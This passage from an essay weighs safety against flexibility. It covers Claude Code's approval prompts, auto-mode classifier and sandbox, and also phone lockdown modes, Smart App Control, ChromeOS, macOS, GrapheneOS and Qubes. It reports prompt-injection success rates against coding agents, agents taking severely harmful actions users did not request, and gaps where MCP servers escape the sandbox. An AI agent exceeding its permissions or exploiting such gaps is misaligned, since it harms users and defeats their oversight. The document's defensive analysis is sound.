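The 13.6% figure may be too low for people working on their own projects. The testers had nothing of their own to lose, and someone who would never let a command delete their company's database might approve the same command in an environment built for a study. But the testers might also have been more careful than usual because they knew someone was evaluating them.

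The 89% may be too high. A dangerous command swapped in from outside probably had little to do with the task, so it would be easier for a classifier to recognise than a harmful action an agent takes while trying to do its job. Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands it used, and if there were only a few, the result could depend heavily on one or two of them. Anthropic was also testing its own product, which it had a commercial reason to promote because auto mode lets customers give Claude longer tasks.

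People did much better in an independent experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, another relied on a model's review, and a third set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

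In the group with rules, participants blocked about 40% of unwanted actions; 148 of 245 ran. The block rates in the other two groups were 20.1 and 14.5 percentage points higher, which implies that people asked to approve each action blocked about 60% and the model about 54%. The rules did badly partly because participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", which brought the prompts back. Participants approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that ran.

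Differences between the two experiments could explain the gap. Yan's participants judged everyday actions instead of shell commands, and 18 prompts may be too few to cause much fatigue. People may therefore review prompts reasonably well when they are rare and easy to understand, but a coding agent in manual mode can produce dozens of technical ones in a day.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a severely harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own modes, and Anthropic recommends manual mode for sensitive work, so the manual sessions may have included more chances for severe harm.

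The evidence favours auto mode over approving prompts out of habit, but it is much less relevant to developers who read every command. Anthropic itself wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for them. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### The allow rules that auto mode suspends

Auto mode has its own small conflict between safety and convenience. Developers who tire of prompts can write allow rules, which approve certain commands in advance. A rule might cover only the command that runs a project's tests, or it might cover every Python program. Because a Python program can delete files or send data anywhere, the broader rule in effect approves almost everything.

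By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every command and another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad in practice. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these percentages are of all users or only those with rules, but very broad rules were common either way.

Claude Code applies allow rules before it runs the classifier, so a broad rule would let the riskiest commands skip the check. Auto mode therefore suspends rules that could approve arbitrary code and keeps the narrow ones. It doesn't change the developer's settings file, and the broad rules apply again when the developer switches to another mode that uses them.

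A broad rule necessarily conflicts with having the classifier check every risky command. But most developers probably wrote the rule to avoid prompts, and auto mode already runs harmless Python programs without prompting. Without the rule, they mainly lose certainty, because the classifier may occasionally block a program that the rule would have allowed. They can reduce these mistakes by telling the classifier which of their company's servers and code repositories to trust.

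For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend that permission systems not treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because people may approve out of fatigue. This supports Anthropic's decision to suspend the rules. Someone who allowed all Python programs after the fortieth prompt of the day may not have meant to exempt them from an automatic check as well.

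Anthropic can safely keep restrictive rules in force across modes because they only reduce what the agent can do without approval. A rule that forbids a command applies in every mode, even when the user has bypassed permissions, and a rule that requires a prompt still produces one in auto mode. An allow rule lets the agent act without asking, so whether it is safe depends on what other protection the mode provides.

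### What the sandbox contains

A sandbox reduces prompts without requiring a person or a model to judge each command. Claude Code's sandbox uses protections built for macOS and Linux. By default, a shell command can change files only in the project folder and contact only websites the user has approved. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains why both limits are necessary. A command with free network access could send out secret files, and a command that could change any file could tamper with the system to regain network access.

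Developers can let sandboxed commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that the sandbox cut prompts by 84%, so a session that would have had 100 prompts would have about 16. That is far fewer than the 50 prompts after which testers blocked only about 5% of dangerous commands. The remaining prompts are also more likely to deserve attention, because many concern something unusual, such as a website the agent hasn't contacted before.

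However, much of what power users add runs outside this sandbox. According to Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*, the sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start, but not MCP servers, Claude Code's own file tools, or hooks (scripts that run automatically at certain points). A stranger's MCP server on the bank developer's laptop can therefore still read files directly. Anthropic offers a separate tool that sandboxes all of Claude Code, including its MCP servers, but it is a research preview and takes more setup.

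Even sandboxed commands can damage the project folder, and by default they can read most other files on the computer. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* warns that allowing access to a broad website such as GitHub can let private data leak out.

Some common tools, including Docker, don't work in the sandbox, so developers have to run them outside it. When the sandbox makes a command fail, Claude may also ask to rerun it outside the sandbox. This brings back the approval prompt when the developer mainly wants to finish the job. Developers can turn these retries off, but then some commands won't work until they change the sandbox's settings.

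Unlike prompts and auto mode, the sandbox still limits the agent when someone has deceived the user, as long as the user doesn't loosen those limits. Scammers use this kind of deception to get people past Android's install warnings.

### Codex and Devin

OpenAI's Codex offers similar choices. It combines approval prompts, fixed rules and a sandbox, and it has a Full Access mode and an Auto-review mode, in which a model reviews actions. For *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026, including Codex and several Claude products. They found that the agents often forced people to choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer that offered little transparency or control.

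Anthropic commissioned a company called Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code and Codex against prompt injection in July 2026. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded:

| Agent and model | With automatic review | With permissions bypassed or full access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with recent Claude models | 0% | 0.09% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% | 19.03% |

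Anthropic's models resisted nearly every attack without auto mode, which left it almost none to stop, so the results Anthropic presents as evidence for auto mode are weak. The Codex results are better evidence that automatic review helps, since Auto-review reduced successful attacks by about 69%.

The comparison between the two companies is less reliable. Anthropic paid for the test, the test left out the protections in each company's own browser extension, and OpenAI had updated Auto-review by the time the results came out. However, Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older Claude model, which should have made the test harder for Claude if it had any effect.

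Another coding agent, Devin, asks the user to approve a whole plan instead of each step, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). People may be better at reviewing a plan, since it is easier to understand than a list of commands and there is only one to read. But a plan to "update the customer database" doesn't show whether the agent will delete a table. Claude Code's users face the same problem after they approve a plan, when they have to choose between auto mode and manual approval for the edits that follow.

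### What a prompt can guarantee

An approval prompt makes a dangerous step depend on the user's answer, so the agent can still reach a forbidden state if the user says yes. Prompts can satisfy a guarantee that the agent does nothing without permission, even if people give permission without thinking. But a guarantee that private data won't reach an attacker is incompatible with letting the user approve anything the agent proposes.

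Auto mode can't provide that guarantee either, because its classifier misses some dangerous actions. A correctly configured sandbox can close particular routes completely. If the bank developer keeps the customer list where the agent's commands and tools can't read it, they can't leak it, whatever anyone approves.

Individuals can set up a sandbox themselves, whereas OpenAI lets only administrators make exceptions to ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode. The remaining conflict is mostly about the effort sandboxing takes. Anthropic calls it "safe but high-maintenance" because each new tool may need access to another folder or website, and somebody has to decide whether to allow it.

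Prompts are still useful for the few decisions that depend on something only the user knows, such as whether a change is ready to publish. The bank developer could use auto mode inside a sandbox for routine work and add a rule that requires a prompt before Claude publishes any code. With only a few prompts a day, the developer would be more likely to read each one.

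## One switch or many: testing, support and who is given finer control

Developers who use Claude Code can combine an automatic check, a sandbox and rules for specific commands. Phone users get much less choice, because Android's Advanced Protection and Apple's Lockdown Mode each put many protections behind one switch. Vendors have some good reasons for this, but the difficulty of testing many combinations is a weaker reason than it sounds, and vendors often give company administrators choices that they don't offer individuals.

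### What the two bundles contain

Google lists 20 protections in Advanced Protection, plus Intrusion Logging, an encrypted record of sensitive system actions that users can skip during setup. Apple's list is shorter but removes more everyday features. These are the main items:

| Area | Android's Advanced Protection | Apple's Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Apps and settings | Blocks apps from unknown sources, keeps the malware scanner on, limits accessibility access, adds a memory check | Blocks new configuration profiles and enrolment in device management |
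| Web | Turns off optimising compilers and WebGPU, which gives pages access to advanced graphics | Turns off the JIT and other complex web technologies |
| Messages and calls | Filters spam, warns about suspicious links, screens calls | Blocks most attachments, link previews and many FaceTime calls from strangers |
| Networks | Blocks 2G | Blocks 2G and leaves insecure Wi-Fi networks |
| Physical access | Restricts USB while locked, locks after signs of theft, restarts after 72 hours locked | Requires the user to unlock the device before connecting it to a computer or accessory |
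| Sharing | No general limits | Removes locations from shared photos, hides shared albums, turns off Game Center |

A configuration profile is a file that can change many settings on an Apple device at once, including its network connections and the certificates it trusts. Device management lets an employer or school send profiles and commands remotely. A malicious profile could route a victim's traffic through an attacker's server, so Apple's Lockdown Mode blocks new profiles. The block has been part of the mode since its announcement in 2022, according to MacRumors' *Apple Announces New Lockdown Mode on iOS 16*.

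The ban doesn't cover phones that an employer enrolled before the user turned on Lockdown Mode. Those phones stay managed, and administrators can still add and remove profiles. If Lockdown Mode is already on, the user has to turn it off, install the profile and turn it on again. The ban therefore makes a malicious profile harder to install, since an attacker would have to talk the victim through turning the mode off, which takes a restart and a passcode, but it doesn't guarantee that a phone has none.

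### What a user gives up to keep one feature

Advanced Protection blocks 2G because attackers can use its weak security to intercept calls. In places with only 2G coverage, a phone may therefore have no mobile service while the mode is on. Someone who lives there has to turn off the whole mode, which returns every setting to what it was before. The three-hour pause doesn't help someone who needs to receive calls all day.

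That person can turn some protections back on separately, because features such as Theft Detection Lock have their own settings. But they have to find each setting and know that it matters, which is the work the single switch was supposed to save. Lockdown Mode lets users exempt apps and websites from its browser limits, but Apple doesn't describe a similar exception for shared albums. Someone who wants to see family photos in a shared album has to use another device or turn the mode off.

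Some people asked for separate controls from the start. One of the most popular comments on MacRumors' report on the 2022 announcement was a request for an "a la carte" version. In another, a reader asked why people couldn't turn off risky features they didn't use.

### The case for a single switch

Most people at risk can't judge each setting. A journalist who has received threats probably doesn't know whether WebGPU is more dangerous than 2G, whereas Google has engineers who study real attacks. Google's *Advanced Protection Mode*, written for app developers, describes a single setting with a preset configuration for people such as journalists and activists. Google accepts that some features will work less well as a result.

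Exceptions also make the promise less clear. If a newsroom tells its staff to turn on Advanced Protection, it can confirm that they did by checking one switch on each device rather than, say, 20 separate settings. Google says the mode prevents anyone from accidentally or maliciously turning off an individual protection. A scammer who wants a victim to allow USB connections has to get the victim to turn off or pause the whole mode, which is more likely to arouse suspicion.

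A fixed bundle also gives researchers a clear target. When Apple announced Lockdown Mode, it offered up to $2 million to people who found ways to bypass it. If every user had a different version of the mode, it would be harder to define what counts as a bypass.

A single switch also helps apps. An Android app can check whether Advanced Protection is on and, if so, turn on stricter settings of its own. If users could change each protection separately, that check would be less informative, and support staff would have to find out which settings a customer had chosen before they could explain why something didn't work. A single switch plausibly avoids this extra work, though outsiders can't tell how much.

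### Testing ten settings with six tests

Each on-off setting doubles the number of combinations, so ten settings give 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and Google's 20 protections would give 1,048,576 if each had its own switch. Testing every combination would be impractical, but a vendor can find many faults with far fewer tests. These faults appear whenever two particular settings are combined, whatever the others are, and a single test checks many pairs at once.

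Six tests are enough to try every pair of ten on/off settings in all four combinations: both on, both off, and each on without the other.

| Test | Settings on | Settings off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A, B, C, D, E, F, G, H, I, J |
| 2 | A, B, C, D, E, F | G, H, I, J |
| 3 | A, B, C, G, H, I | D, E, F, J |
| 4 | A, D, E, G, H, J | B, C, F, I |
| 5 | B, D, F, G, I, J | A, C, E, H |
| 6 | C, E, F, H, I, J | A, B, D, G |

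Each setting is on in three of tests 2 to 6, and no two settings are on in the same three. Two groups of three chosen from five tests must overlap, so any two settings are both on in at least one test. Because their groups differ, each is also on at least once while the other is off. Both are off in test 1.

Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues (2011), in *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays*, give the general rule. To cover every pair among k settings, the smallest number of tests is the lowest n for which

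C(n − 1, ⌈n/2⌉) ≥ k,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and ⌈n/2⌉ is half of n, rounded up. Five tests can handle only C(4, 3) = 4 settings, while six can handle C(5, 3) = 10. For Google's 20 protections, eight tests would be enough.

Larger combinations need more tests. For ten settings, Lawrence and colleagues give these minimums, with a range where the exact number was unknown:

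| What the tests cover | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| Every pair | 6 |
| Every group of three | 12 |
| Every group of four | 24 |
| Every group of five | 48 to 56 |
| Every group of six | 96 to 116 |
| All ten together | 1,024 |

### How many conditions real failures involve

Researchers at NIST studied how far down this table testers need to go. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) collected evidence on how many conditions had to be true at once to trigger a failure. In 109 medical device recalls, testing all pairs of conditions would have detected 97% of the reported flaws, and only three flaws needed more than two conditions. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* describes one that needed four: the device had given a dose on demand, 31 days had passed, the pump time was unchanged and the battery was charged.

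In early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two factors triggered more than 70% of the documented failures, and none needed more than six. The results were similar for 329 error reports from a large NASA data system. NIST still reports that it has never seen a failure involving more than six factors. It recommends that tests cover combinations of four to six factors, because testing only pairs misses too many failures. In tests of planning software for a NASA spacecraft, covering all pairs found only about half the bugs in some components.

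This evidence has limits. The medical study left out 233 of 342 recalls because the reports lacked detail, and a failure that needs seven conditions may be so rare that nobody reports it. Also, many of the conditions were inputs, such as a long file name, rather than settings. A fault that appears only when a user allows 2G, blocks WebGPU and opens a certain kind of page depends on two settings and one input, so a vendor has to test various inputs with each combination of settings.

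*Test them all, is it worth it?* (2017) is closer to the problem of separate switches. It tested more than 26,000 configurations of JHipster, a tool that generates web applications, and 35.70% of them failed. A vendor that offered many switches without testing the combinations could therefore ship a lot of broken ones. But testing them all was possible, and took 80 machines four nights. At about ten minutes of computer time each, the same machines could test 1,024 configurations in around two hours. Carefully chosen samples also found faults more effectively than the project's own 12 standard configurations, though some samples were too large for its testing budget.

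Phones are more expensive to test than a web tool, because vendors have to repeat the tests on different models. With 50 models, covering every pair of ten settings would take 300 runs, compared with 51,200 for every combination. A company the size of Google or Apple could afford the 300 runs.

### Why attackers may not follow the pattern

Accidental faults tend to involve few conditions because nobody is trying to hide them, but attackers can look for rare combinations or create them. Kampel, Kitsos and Simos (2022) used combinatorial testing in *Locating Hardware Trojans Using Combinatorial Testing for Cryptographic Circuits* to find malicious circuits that stay inactive until a certain pattern of inputs arrives. Their method could locate any such circuit with a trigger of up to eight inputs. An attacker who knew this could choose a longer trigger. Covering every pattern of t on-off inputs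 takes at least 2ᵗ tests, so a 40-input trigger would require more than a trillion.

Ordinary tests also check whether a phone works, not whether someone can break into it. If Google let users keep 2G on in Advanced Protection, passing every test would confirm that calls and apps still worked but wouldn't reveal what a spy could do with the 2G connection.

But ordinary tests can't prove the full bundle safe either. Most of these protections only remove steps an attacker could use, so turning on 19 of the 20 should leave a user at least as safe as someone with an ordinary phone, even if nobody has tested that combination. The main exceptions are protections that add new code, as Edge did with its WebAssembly interpreter. So the stronger security objection to separate switches is that users might believe they have the full protection when they don't.

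A vendor could meet much of that objection by allowing one exception at a time and displaying it clearly. With 20 protections, the vendor would have 21 versions to test, the full bundle and 20 with one protection turned off. Allowing up to two exceptions would raise the number to 1 + 20 + 190 = 211. Users would have to judge only the setting that was causing them trouble.

### The choices that administrators get

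Bundling some protections together looks like a product decision, because vendors already offer them separately to organisations. Bayton's *What is Advanced Protection, and can it be managed?* explains that administrators of Android devices can use separate policies to block sideloading, keep the malware scanner on and restrict USB access. Google doesn't offer them separate policies for the memory check or Intrusion Logging. In early 2026, administrators could set many of the parts but couldn't turn on Advanced Protection itself, which Google planned to allow with Android 17.

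ChatGPT's administrators can likewise keep chosen apps available in Lockdown Mode, and Chrome's can allow extensions that block requests with their own code.

Vendors can reply that administrators are more likely than ordinary users to have training, and that somebody can hold them responsible for mistakes. OpenAI also lets eligible Enterprise and Edu administrators review records of supported app activity, so they may notice if an exception goes wrong.

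Administrators are also harder for scammers to coach. A scammer who phones an employee can't get them to change a setting that only the administrator controls. The scammer would have to deceive the administrator too, who isn't under the same pressure and can ask why the change is necessary. Individuals are their own administrators, so a scammer has to persuade only one person. This is probably the best argument for treating administrators and individuals differently.

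But vendors don't check whether administrators have any training. OpenAI applies the same fixed limits to self-serve ChatGPT Business accounts as to personal ones, perhaps because the finer controls depend on features of its managed plans. A small company with an expert security engineer may therefore get less choice than a large one with a careless administrator. An administrator's mistake can also expose hundreds of people at once.

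The difference is hardest on some of the people these modes are meant for, such as the many activists and freelance journalists who have no IT department. Vendors could give them some of the same protection against coaching by making them wait a day before an exception takes effect, as Google does for unregistered apps, or by letting them name a trusted person who has to approve it.

### Smart App Control, a switch that was hard to reverse

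For years, users who made one exception to Smart App Control, a hardened mode in Windows 11, could lose all its future protection. The mode checks each app before it runs and allows it if Microsoft's online service predicts that it is safe. If the service can't determine this, the app needs a valid signature from its developer to run.

On a new installation, Smart App Control started in an evaluation mode, which monitored how the person used the computer but blocked nothing. Microsoft's *What is Smart App Control* explained that Windows used this period to check whether the feature would get in the way too often, as it might for developers and some corporate users. If so, Windows turned it off. Microsoft in effect sorted people into those who wanted security and those who needed flexibility. The developer at the bank needs both, and would probably have ended up without the protection.

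Smart App Control had no way to exempt a single app, and anyone who turned it off had to reset or reinstall Windows to get it back. *Windows Smart App Control blocking Windows Office 365 offline installer* (Tomashevich, December 2025) describes turning it off to install Microsoft's own Office software, then being unable to turn it back on without a clean installation. *Smart App Control finally lets you turn it off without resetting the OS* (Windows Latest, 2025) reports that when Smart App Control blocked a popular streaming tool, Microsoft's support staff told a user to turn the feature off.

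Microsoft gave two reasons for the rule. It wanted to be sure that no untrusted apps were already running when the protection started, and Microsoft's *Smart App Control* added that the feature was designed to protect a device for its entire lifetime. The first reason has some merit, because malware that ran while the protection was off might have altered Windows, and turning the protection back on wouldn't undo that. But the rule didn't remove malware from those computers either. Most people who had turned the feature off were unlikely to reinstall Windows to get it back, so they stayed unprotected against new malware too.

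Microsoft has since dropped the rule. It told Windows Latest in December 2025 that it was doing so "based on feedback", and announced the change in January 2026. It then withdrew the announcement and postponed the change, according to Windows Report's *Smart App Control Still Requires Clean Windows 11 Install After Microsoft Reversal*. TechRepublic's *Microsoft’s Latest Windows 11 Update Adds New Features, Strengthens Security* reported that the change arrived in the April update for the two main versions of Windows 11. Microsoft's *April 30, 2026—KB5083806 (OS Build 28000.1896) Preview* (2026) extended it to a third. According to Geek Rewind's *How to Turn On or Off Smart App Control in Windows 11*, a bug later left some computers unable to turn the feature back on, and Microsoft fixed the bug for newer versions in October.

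The delay and the bug suggest the change took some engineering work. But Microsoft cited feedback rather than a new technique, and Windows Latest reported that the feature still decides what to block in the same way. The clean-install rule therefore looks like a choice. Microsoft accepted a slightly weaker guarantee, and people who turn the feature off for ten minutes no longer lose it for good.

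Users can now turn Smart App Control off, run a blocked installer and turn it on again. This should work well for an app like Office, where the installer was the problem. It probably won't help with an unsigned tool that someone uses every day, because Windows checks apps when they run and may block the tool the next time it starts. Brink's *Turn On or Off Smart App Control in Windows 11* still lists no way to exempt a single app. Microsoft's advice is to ask the app's developer to sign it, which doesn't help much if the user wrote the program.

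## Running both side by side: separate compartments and narrower interfaces

Someone who needs one tool that Smart App Control blocks has to turn off the protection for the whole computer. ChromeOS, macOS and GrapheneOS leave their protections on and either put such tools in a separate compartment or give them an interface with less access than they used to have. This took a lot of engineering, and each system still has software that won't run.

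### ChromeOS's Developer Mode

A Chromebook checks its system software every time it starts (verified boot), so malware that alters the system files can't survive a restart unnoticed. ChromeOS's Developer Mode relaxes this check. According to Chromium's *Developer mode*, the device can then start software that Google hasn't signed, and the user gets a root shell, a command line with full control of the system.

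Switching into or out of the mode erases the user's local data, presumably so that a thief can't use the mode to read the owner's files. If the user makes the system files writable, verification will fail even if their contents haven't changed, and the user will need a recovery image to return to normal.

Chromium's *Developer Mode* document argues that without the mode, developers would probably find their own ways around verified boot. That is a good reason to offer a way around it, but someone who only wanted a compiler and a text editor had to give up verification of the whole system to get them.

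Developer Mode on Chromebooks can also put people who never use it at risk. GCVE (2025), a public catalogue of vulnerabilities, describes a flaw in the procedure for entering the mode. The flaw let anyone holding a company's or school's Chromebook get full control by pressing certain keys, even if the administrator had blocked Developer Mode.

### The layers of ChromeOS's Linux environment

Google later added a Linux environment that users can turn on in the ordinary settings, without Developer Mode. Chromium's *Running Custom Containers Under ChromeOS* describes it as several layers:

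| Layer | What it does | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Container | Holds the user's Linux system and programs | The virtual machine's files, from the user's changes and mistakes |
| Virtual machine | Runs the container with its own kernel, the core of an operating system | ChromeOS's kernel, from flaws that a program exploits inside |
| crosvm | Supplies the virtual machine's screen, disk and other devices | The rest of ChromeOS, because crosvm itself runs in strict sandboxes |
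| ChromeOS | Runs the browser and everything else | Its own system files, through verified boot |

Google runs Linux programs in a virtual machine rather than in containers alone because all containers on a computer share its kernel, so one kernel flaw could expose everything. It treats the virtual machine as the security boundary and everything inside as untrusted. ChromeOS also verifies the virtual machine's standard image, which is read-only. Linux programs stop when the user logs out and don't restart by themselves, which makes it harder for malware to keep running.

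This design shows that running unreviewed programs doesn't have to conflict with verified boot. The programs can do almost anything inside the virtual machine, but their normal operation doesn't change ChromeOS's system files.

Google had to write crosvm and about ten other components to do this. It says its tests showed a negligible loss of speed for users, but gives no figures. Running a second virtual machine inside the first is slow on devices with less than 8 GB of memory.

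Some software still doesn't work. VirtualBox needs to add code to the kernel, which the standard virtual machine doesn't allow. Synergy, which shares one keyboard and mouse between computers, has to capture and imitate input in every window. Google says it will never allow this from a container, because the same access would let a malicious program type into the browser. That conflict with security is unavoidable, but designers could probably support many of the other missing features with more work.

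### The bridges into the virtual machine

A completely isolated virtual machine would be of little use, so ChromeOS lets users share some data and devices with it. The virtual machine can't access a ChromeOS folder until the user shares it. Users can paste text into a Linux program, but the program can't read the clipboard on its own, since the clipboard might contain a password. USB devices and the microphone have their own controls in the settings.

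Exploit-DB, an archive of published attacks, documents a flaw in one of these bridges from when the Linux environment was in beta. ChromeOS used a network connection to send the virtual machine requests to open programs, and the service that received them did not check who sent them. A ChromeOS app with network permission could make the service open the text editor Vim with an extra instruction that made Vim run any command. The attack went from ChromeOS into the virtual machine, so it threatened the developer's code and files there.

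According to the same report, graphics messages passed from the virtual machine to the browser unfiltered. In 2025, GCVE listed a flaw in another component, ChromeOS's virtual graphics, that might have let a malicious virtual machine escape, though the entry records no attacks.

The separation between compartments can also fail. In July 2026, Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* reported a flaw in KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines. The flaw let a virtual machine take full control of the computer hosting it. ChromeOS uses KVM, but the report focuses on cloud services, and it is unclear whether the flaw affected Chromebooks.

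Even perfect isolation wouldn't protect what the user puts inside a container. Google warns that a malicious program in the container can steal any password typed there. In *The Problem* (2025), a developer who wanted to run strangers' code from GitHub dealt with this risk by creating a second container, so that one was for trusted work and the other for everything else. The two containers share a kernel, so by Google's reasoning two virtual machines would be safer. ChromeOS can run several virtual machines at once if the device has enough memory.

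### How macOS moved extensions out of the kernel

Kernel extensions used to let other companies add code to the core of macOS, for example to support a new device or scan for malware. This code had full access to the system, and one mistake could crash the Mac. OSnews' *Extensions are moving away from the macOS kernel* describes them as a malware developer's next best thing to installing a malicious kernel.

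In 2019, macOS 10.15 introduced system extensions, which run outside the kernel with only the privileges they need. Apple's *Securely extending the kernel in macOS* lists three interfaces for them. DriverKit supports drivers for USB and input devices, EndpointSecurity supports malware scanners and similar products, and NetworkExtension supports VPNs and other network tools.

With EndpointSecurity, Apple's kernel code detects that a program is about to start and sends a request for approval to the scanner, which runs as a separate program. If the scanner crashes, the Mac keeps running. The Eclectic Light Company's *How macOS is moving away from kernel extensions* (2024) explains that Apple had to write new kernel extensions and change existing ones for these interfaces to work. Apple had encouraged developers to switch for years, but according to OSnews, its support didn't make this feasible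 until much later.

Unlike an ad blocker that gives Chrome a list of rules, a scanner still runs its own code on each event and can see much of what the user does. The move therefore protects users mainly from mistakes and from attackers who exploit those mistakes, and less from a dishonest security company.

Some products lost functions at first. Early releases of macOS 11 exempted about 50 of Apple's own apps and services from firewalls that used NetworkExtension. Little Snitch and LuLu could no longer monitor those apps' traffic, as they had through kernel extensions. The researcher Patrick Wardle showed that malware could hide its traffic behind an exempt app, and Apple removed the exemptions in macOS 11.2. The new interface could evidently have covered those apps from the start, so the loss resulted from Apple's decision to exempt them.

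### Loading an old kernel extension today

On Macs with Apple's own processors, users can still load a kernel extension, but they have to lower the Mac's startup protection first:

1. Hold the power button at startup to enter recovery mode.
2. Change the security setting to Reduced Security and allow kernel extensions.
3. Enter an administrator's password.
4. Approve the extension in macOS and restart.

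Malware running on the Mac can't hold down the power button, so it can't easily complete these steps alone. A scammer could still coach someone through them. Apple Pay may stop working while a kernel extension is loaded, because macOS can no longer verify that nothing has interfered with it.

MacRumors' *Apple Updates Platform Security Guide* (2021) reported that future Macs with Apple's processors would not support kernel extensions. More than five years later, Apple advises against them but still explains how to load them. The procedure now matters to more people because, according to MacRumors' *What's Gone in macOS Golden Gate and What's Next in macOS 28* (2026), macOS 27 runs only on Macs with Apple's processors.

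### GrapheneOS's settings for each app

GrapheneOS is hardened by default but lets users install apps from anywhere and relax some protections for individual apps. It also replaces some of Android's broad permissions with narrower ones.

Android's Contacts permission, for example, lets an app read and change every contact on the phone, and many messaging apps refuse to work without it. GrapheneOS's *Usage guide* describes an alternative called Contact Scopes. The app behaves as if it had the permission, but it sees no contacts until the user chooses some. The bank developer could share just one friend's name and phone number. Storage Scopes does the same for files. Its main drawback is that a reinstalled app can't access its old files until the user grants access again.

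GrapheneOS treats Google's software the same way. Google Play services has special privileges on most Android phones, but GrapheneOS users can install it as a set of ordinary sandboxed apps. In a comment on LWN, a Linux news site, the project explained that Android Auto also runs in a sandbox, although it gets more access than other apps if the user allows it.

Unlike Android's Advanced Protection, GrapheneOS doesn't block accessibility access for third-party apps. It strongly advises people to avoid these apps if they can, and plans to add safeguards that still let them work. People who need an automation tool can therefore use one, but for now that advice is their only protection against malicious apps with this access.

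### What hardening does to ordinary apps

GrapheneOS has its own memory allocator, the code that gives programs memory. According to the security company Synacktiv, it is designed to protect against memory corruption. An app with a memory bug may seem to work on another phone but is more likely to crash on GrapheneOS. *Exploit Protection Compatibility Mode*, a guide by a community member, describes a switch that relaxes this protection for a single app. The user can keep using that app without reducing protection for the others.

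GrapheneOS also starts each app from scratch instead of copying a process that Android prepared in advance. This gives each app its own memory layout, so an attacker can't use one app's layout to attack another. Apps take about 200 milliseconds longer to start on expensive phones, and the delay is more noticeable on cheap ones.

### Apps that refuse to run

Other apps would work on GrapheneOS, but their developers block it. Many use Play Integrity, a Google service that checks whether an app is running unmodified on a phone that Google has certified. GrapheneOS isn't certified, so it passes only the most basic check.

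*GrapheneOS calls out Google over the shortage of Google Wallet alternatives* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Google Wallet's contactless payments don't work on GrapheneOS. People in Europe can use alternatives such as Curve Pay, but North America, where about 35% of GrapheneOS users live, has few. *GrapheneOS призывает к бунту* (Antipov, 2026) reports that some Volkswagen owners lost remote access to their cars.

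Refusals can also come and go. Users in *Wero payments and Play Integrity checks in the Dutch ASN Bank app* (2026) say the bank's app still opened on GrapheneOS after an October update but sometimes blocked payments. *GrapheneOS isn't pulling any punches in its beef with Revolut* (Horne, 2026) reports that some users had trouble logging in to Revolut's banking app, which GrapheneOS had got working again after an earlier block. Revolut didn't comment on the accusation that it was targeting GrapheneOS.

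Google's case for Play Integrity is that apps using its features have 80% less unauthorised use on average than other apps (Elliott and Lynch, 2025, *Stronger threat detection, simpler integration*). Developers who use these features may also take other precautions, which could account for some of the difference. The figure also doesn't show how much fraud comes from GrapheneOS phones.

The rules about updates are harder to defend. On Android 13 and later, the strictest check requires a security update from the past year, but on older versions it doesn't require a recent update. A certified phone running an older version can therefore pass with years of unpatched flaws, while a fully updated GrapheneOS phone fails.

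GrapheneOS's *Attestation compatibility guide* proposes hardware attestation, which Android already includes, as an alternative. A protected part of the phone signs a certificate that identifies the operating system, its update level and the app that requested it. A bank's server could check the signature and compare the system's key with the keys GrapheneOS publishes. The guide lists 21 keys, one for each supported model, and the bank would have to add more as new phones come out.

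EPI, the company behind the Wero payment system, rejected this idea in a letter that a user posted, arguing that hardware attestation can't verify the app or the running operating system. GrapheneOS's account is more convincing, because its guide specifies which parts of the certificate identify the app and operating system, and Play Integrity's strictest check also relies on hardware attestation. EPI's better argument is that its fraud models need the other signals that Play Integrity combines. But a payment company could accept GrapheneOS phones with lower spending limits while it gathered evidence.

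This conflict is more a choice than a technical necessity, though supporting GrapheneOS would take a bank some work for what may be few customers. GrapheneOS's developers can make its phones compatible with nearly every app, but the bank decides whether to accept them.

### Qubes OS

Qubes OS, an operating system for personal computers, takes separation furthest by running almost everything in separate virtual machines, known as qubes. The bank developer could have one for email, one for the customer list and one for code from strangers. This uses a lot of memory, and its developers recommend at least 16 GB.

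Users can copy text and files between qubes, and a framework called qrexec controls which qubes may send requests to others. Qubes OS has published bulletins about failures in these mechanisms: a clipboard leak in 2014, a file-copying flaw in 2015 and a way around qrexec's rules in 2018.

*Qubes Security Bulletin 089* (2023) shows how widening an interface between compartments can make it less secure. A new type of qrexec message raised the maximum size of a request from 64 bytes to about 65,000, and the code that checked the length had an error. So a malicious qube could corrupt memory in the program that handles requests, which runs in the part of Qubes OS that controls everything else. The Qubes team thought an attack very unlikely but couldn't rule it out.

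However, most of Qubes OS's 116 security bulletins concern flaws in processors or in Xen, the software that keeps the qubes apart. One of the most recent, *QSB-116*, warned in July 2026 that a malicious qube might be able to take over the whole system. Users of any of these designs still depend on prompt updates.

### When separation removes the conflict

Suppose compartment A holds the customer list and compartment B holds a stranger's tool. Let T_A and T_B be the steps available in each. If nothing in one compartment can affect the other, the whole system can reach exactly the pairs of states in

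R(T_A) × R(T_B).

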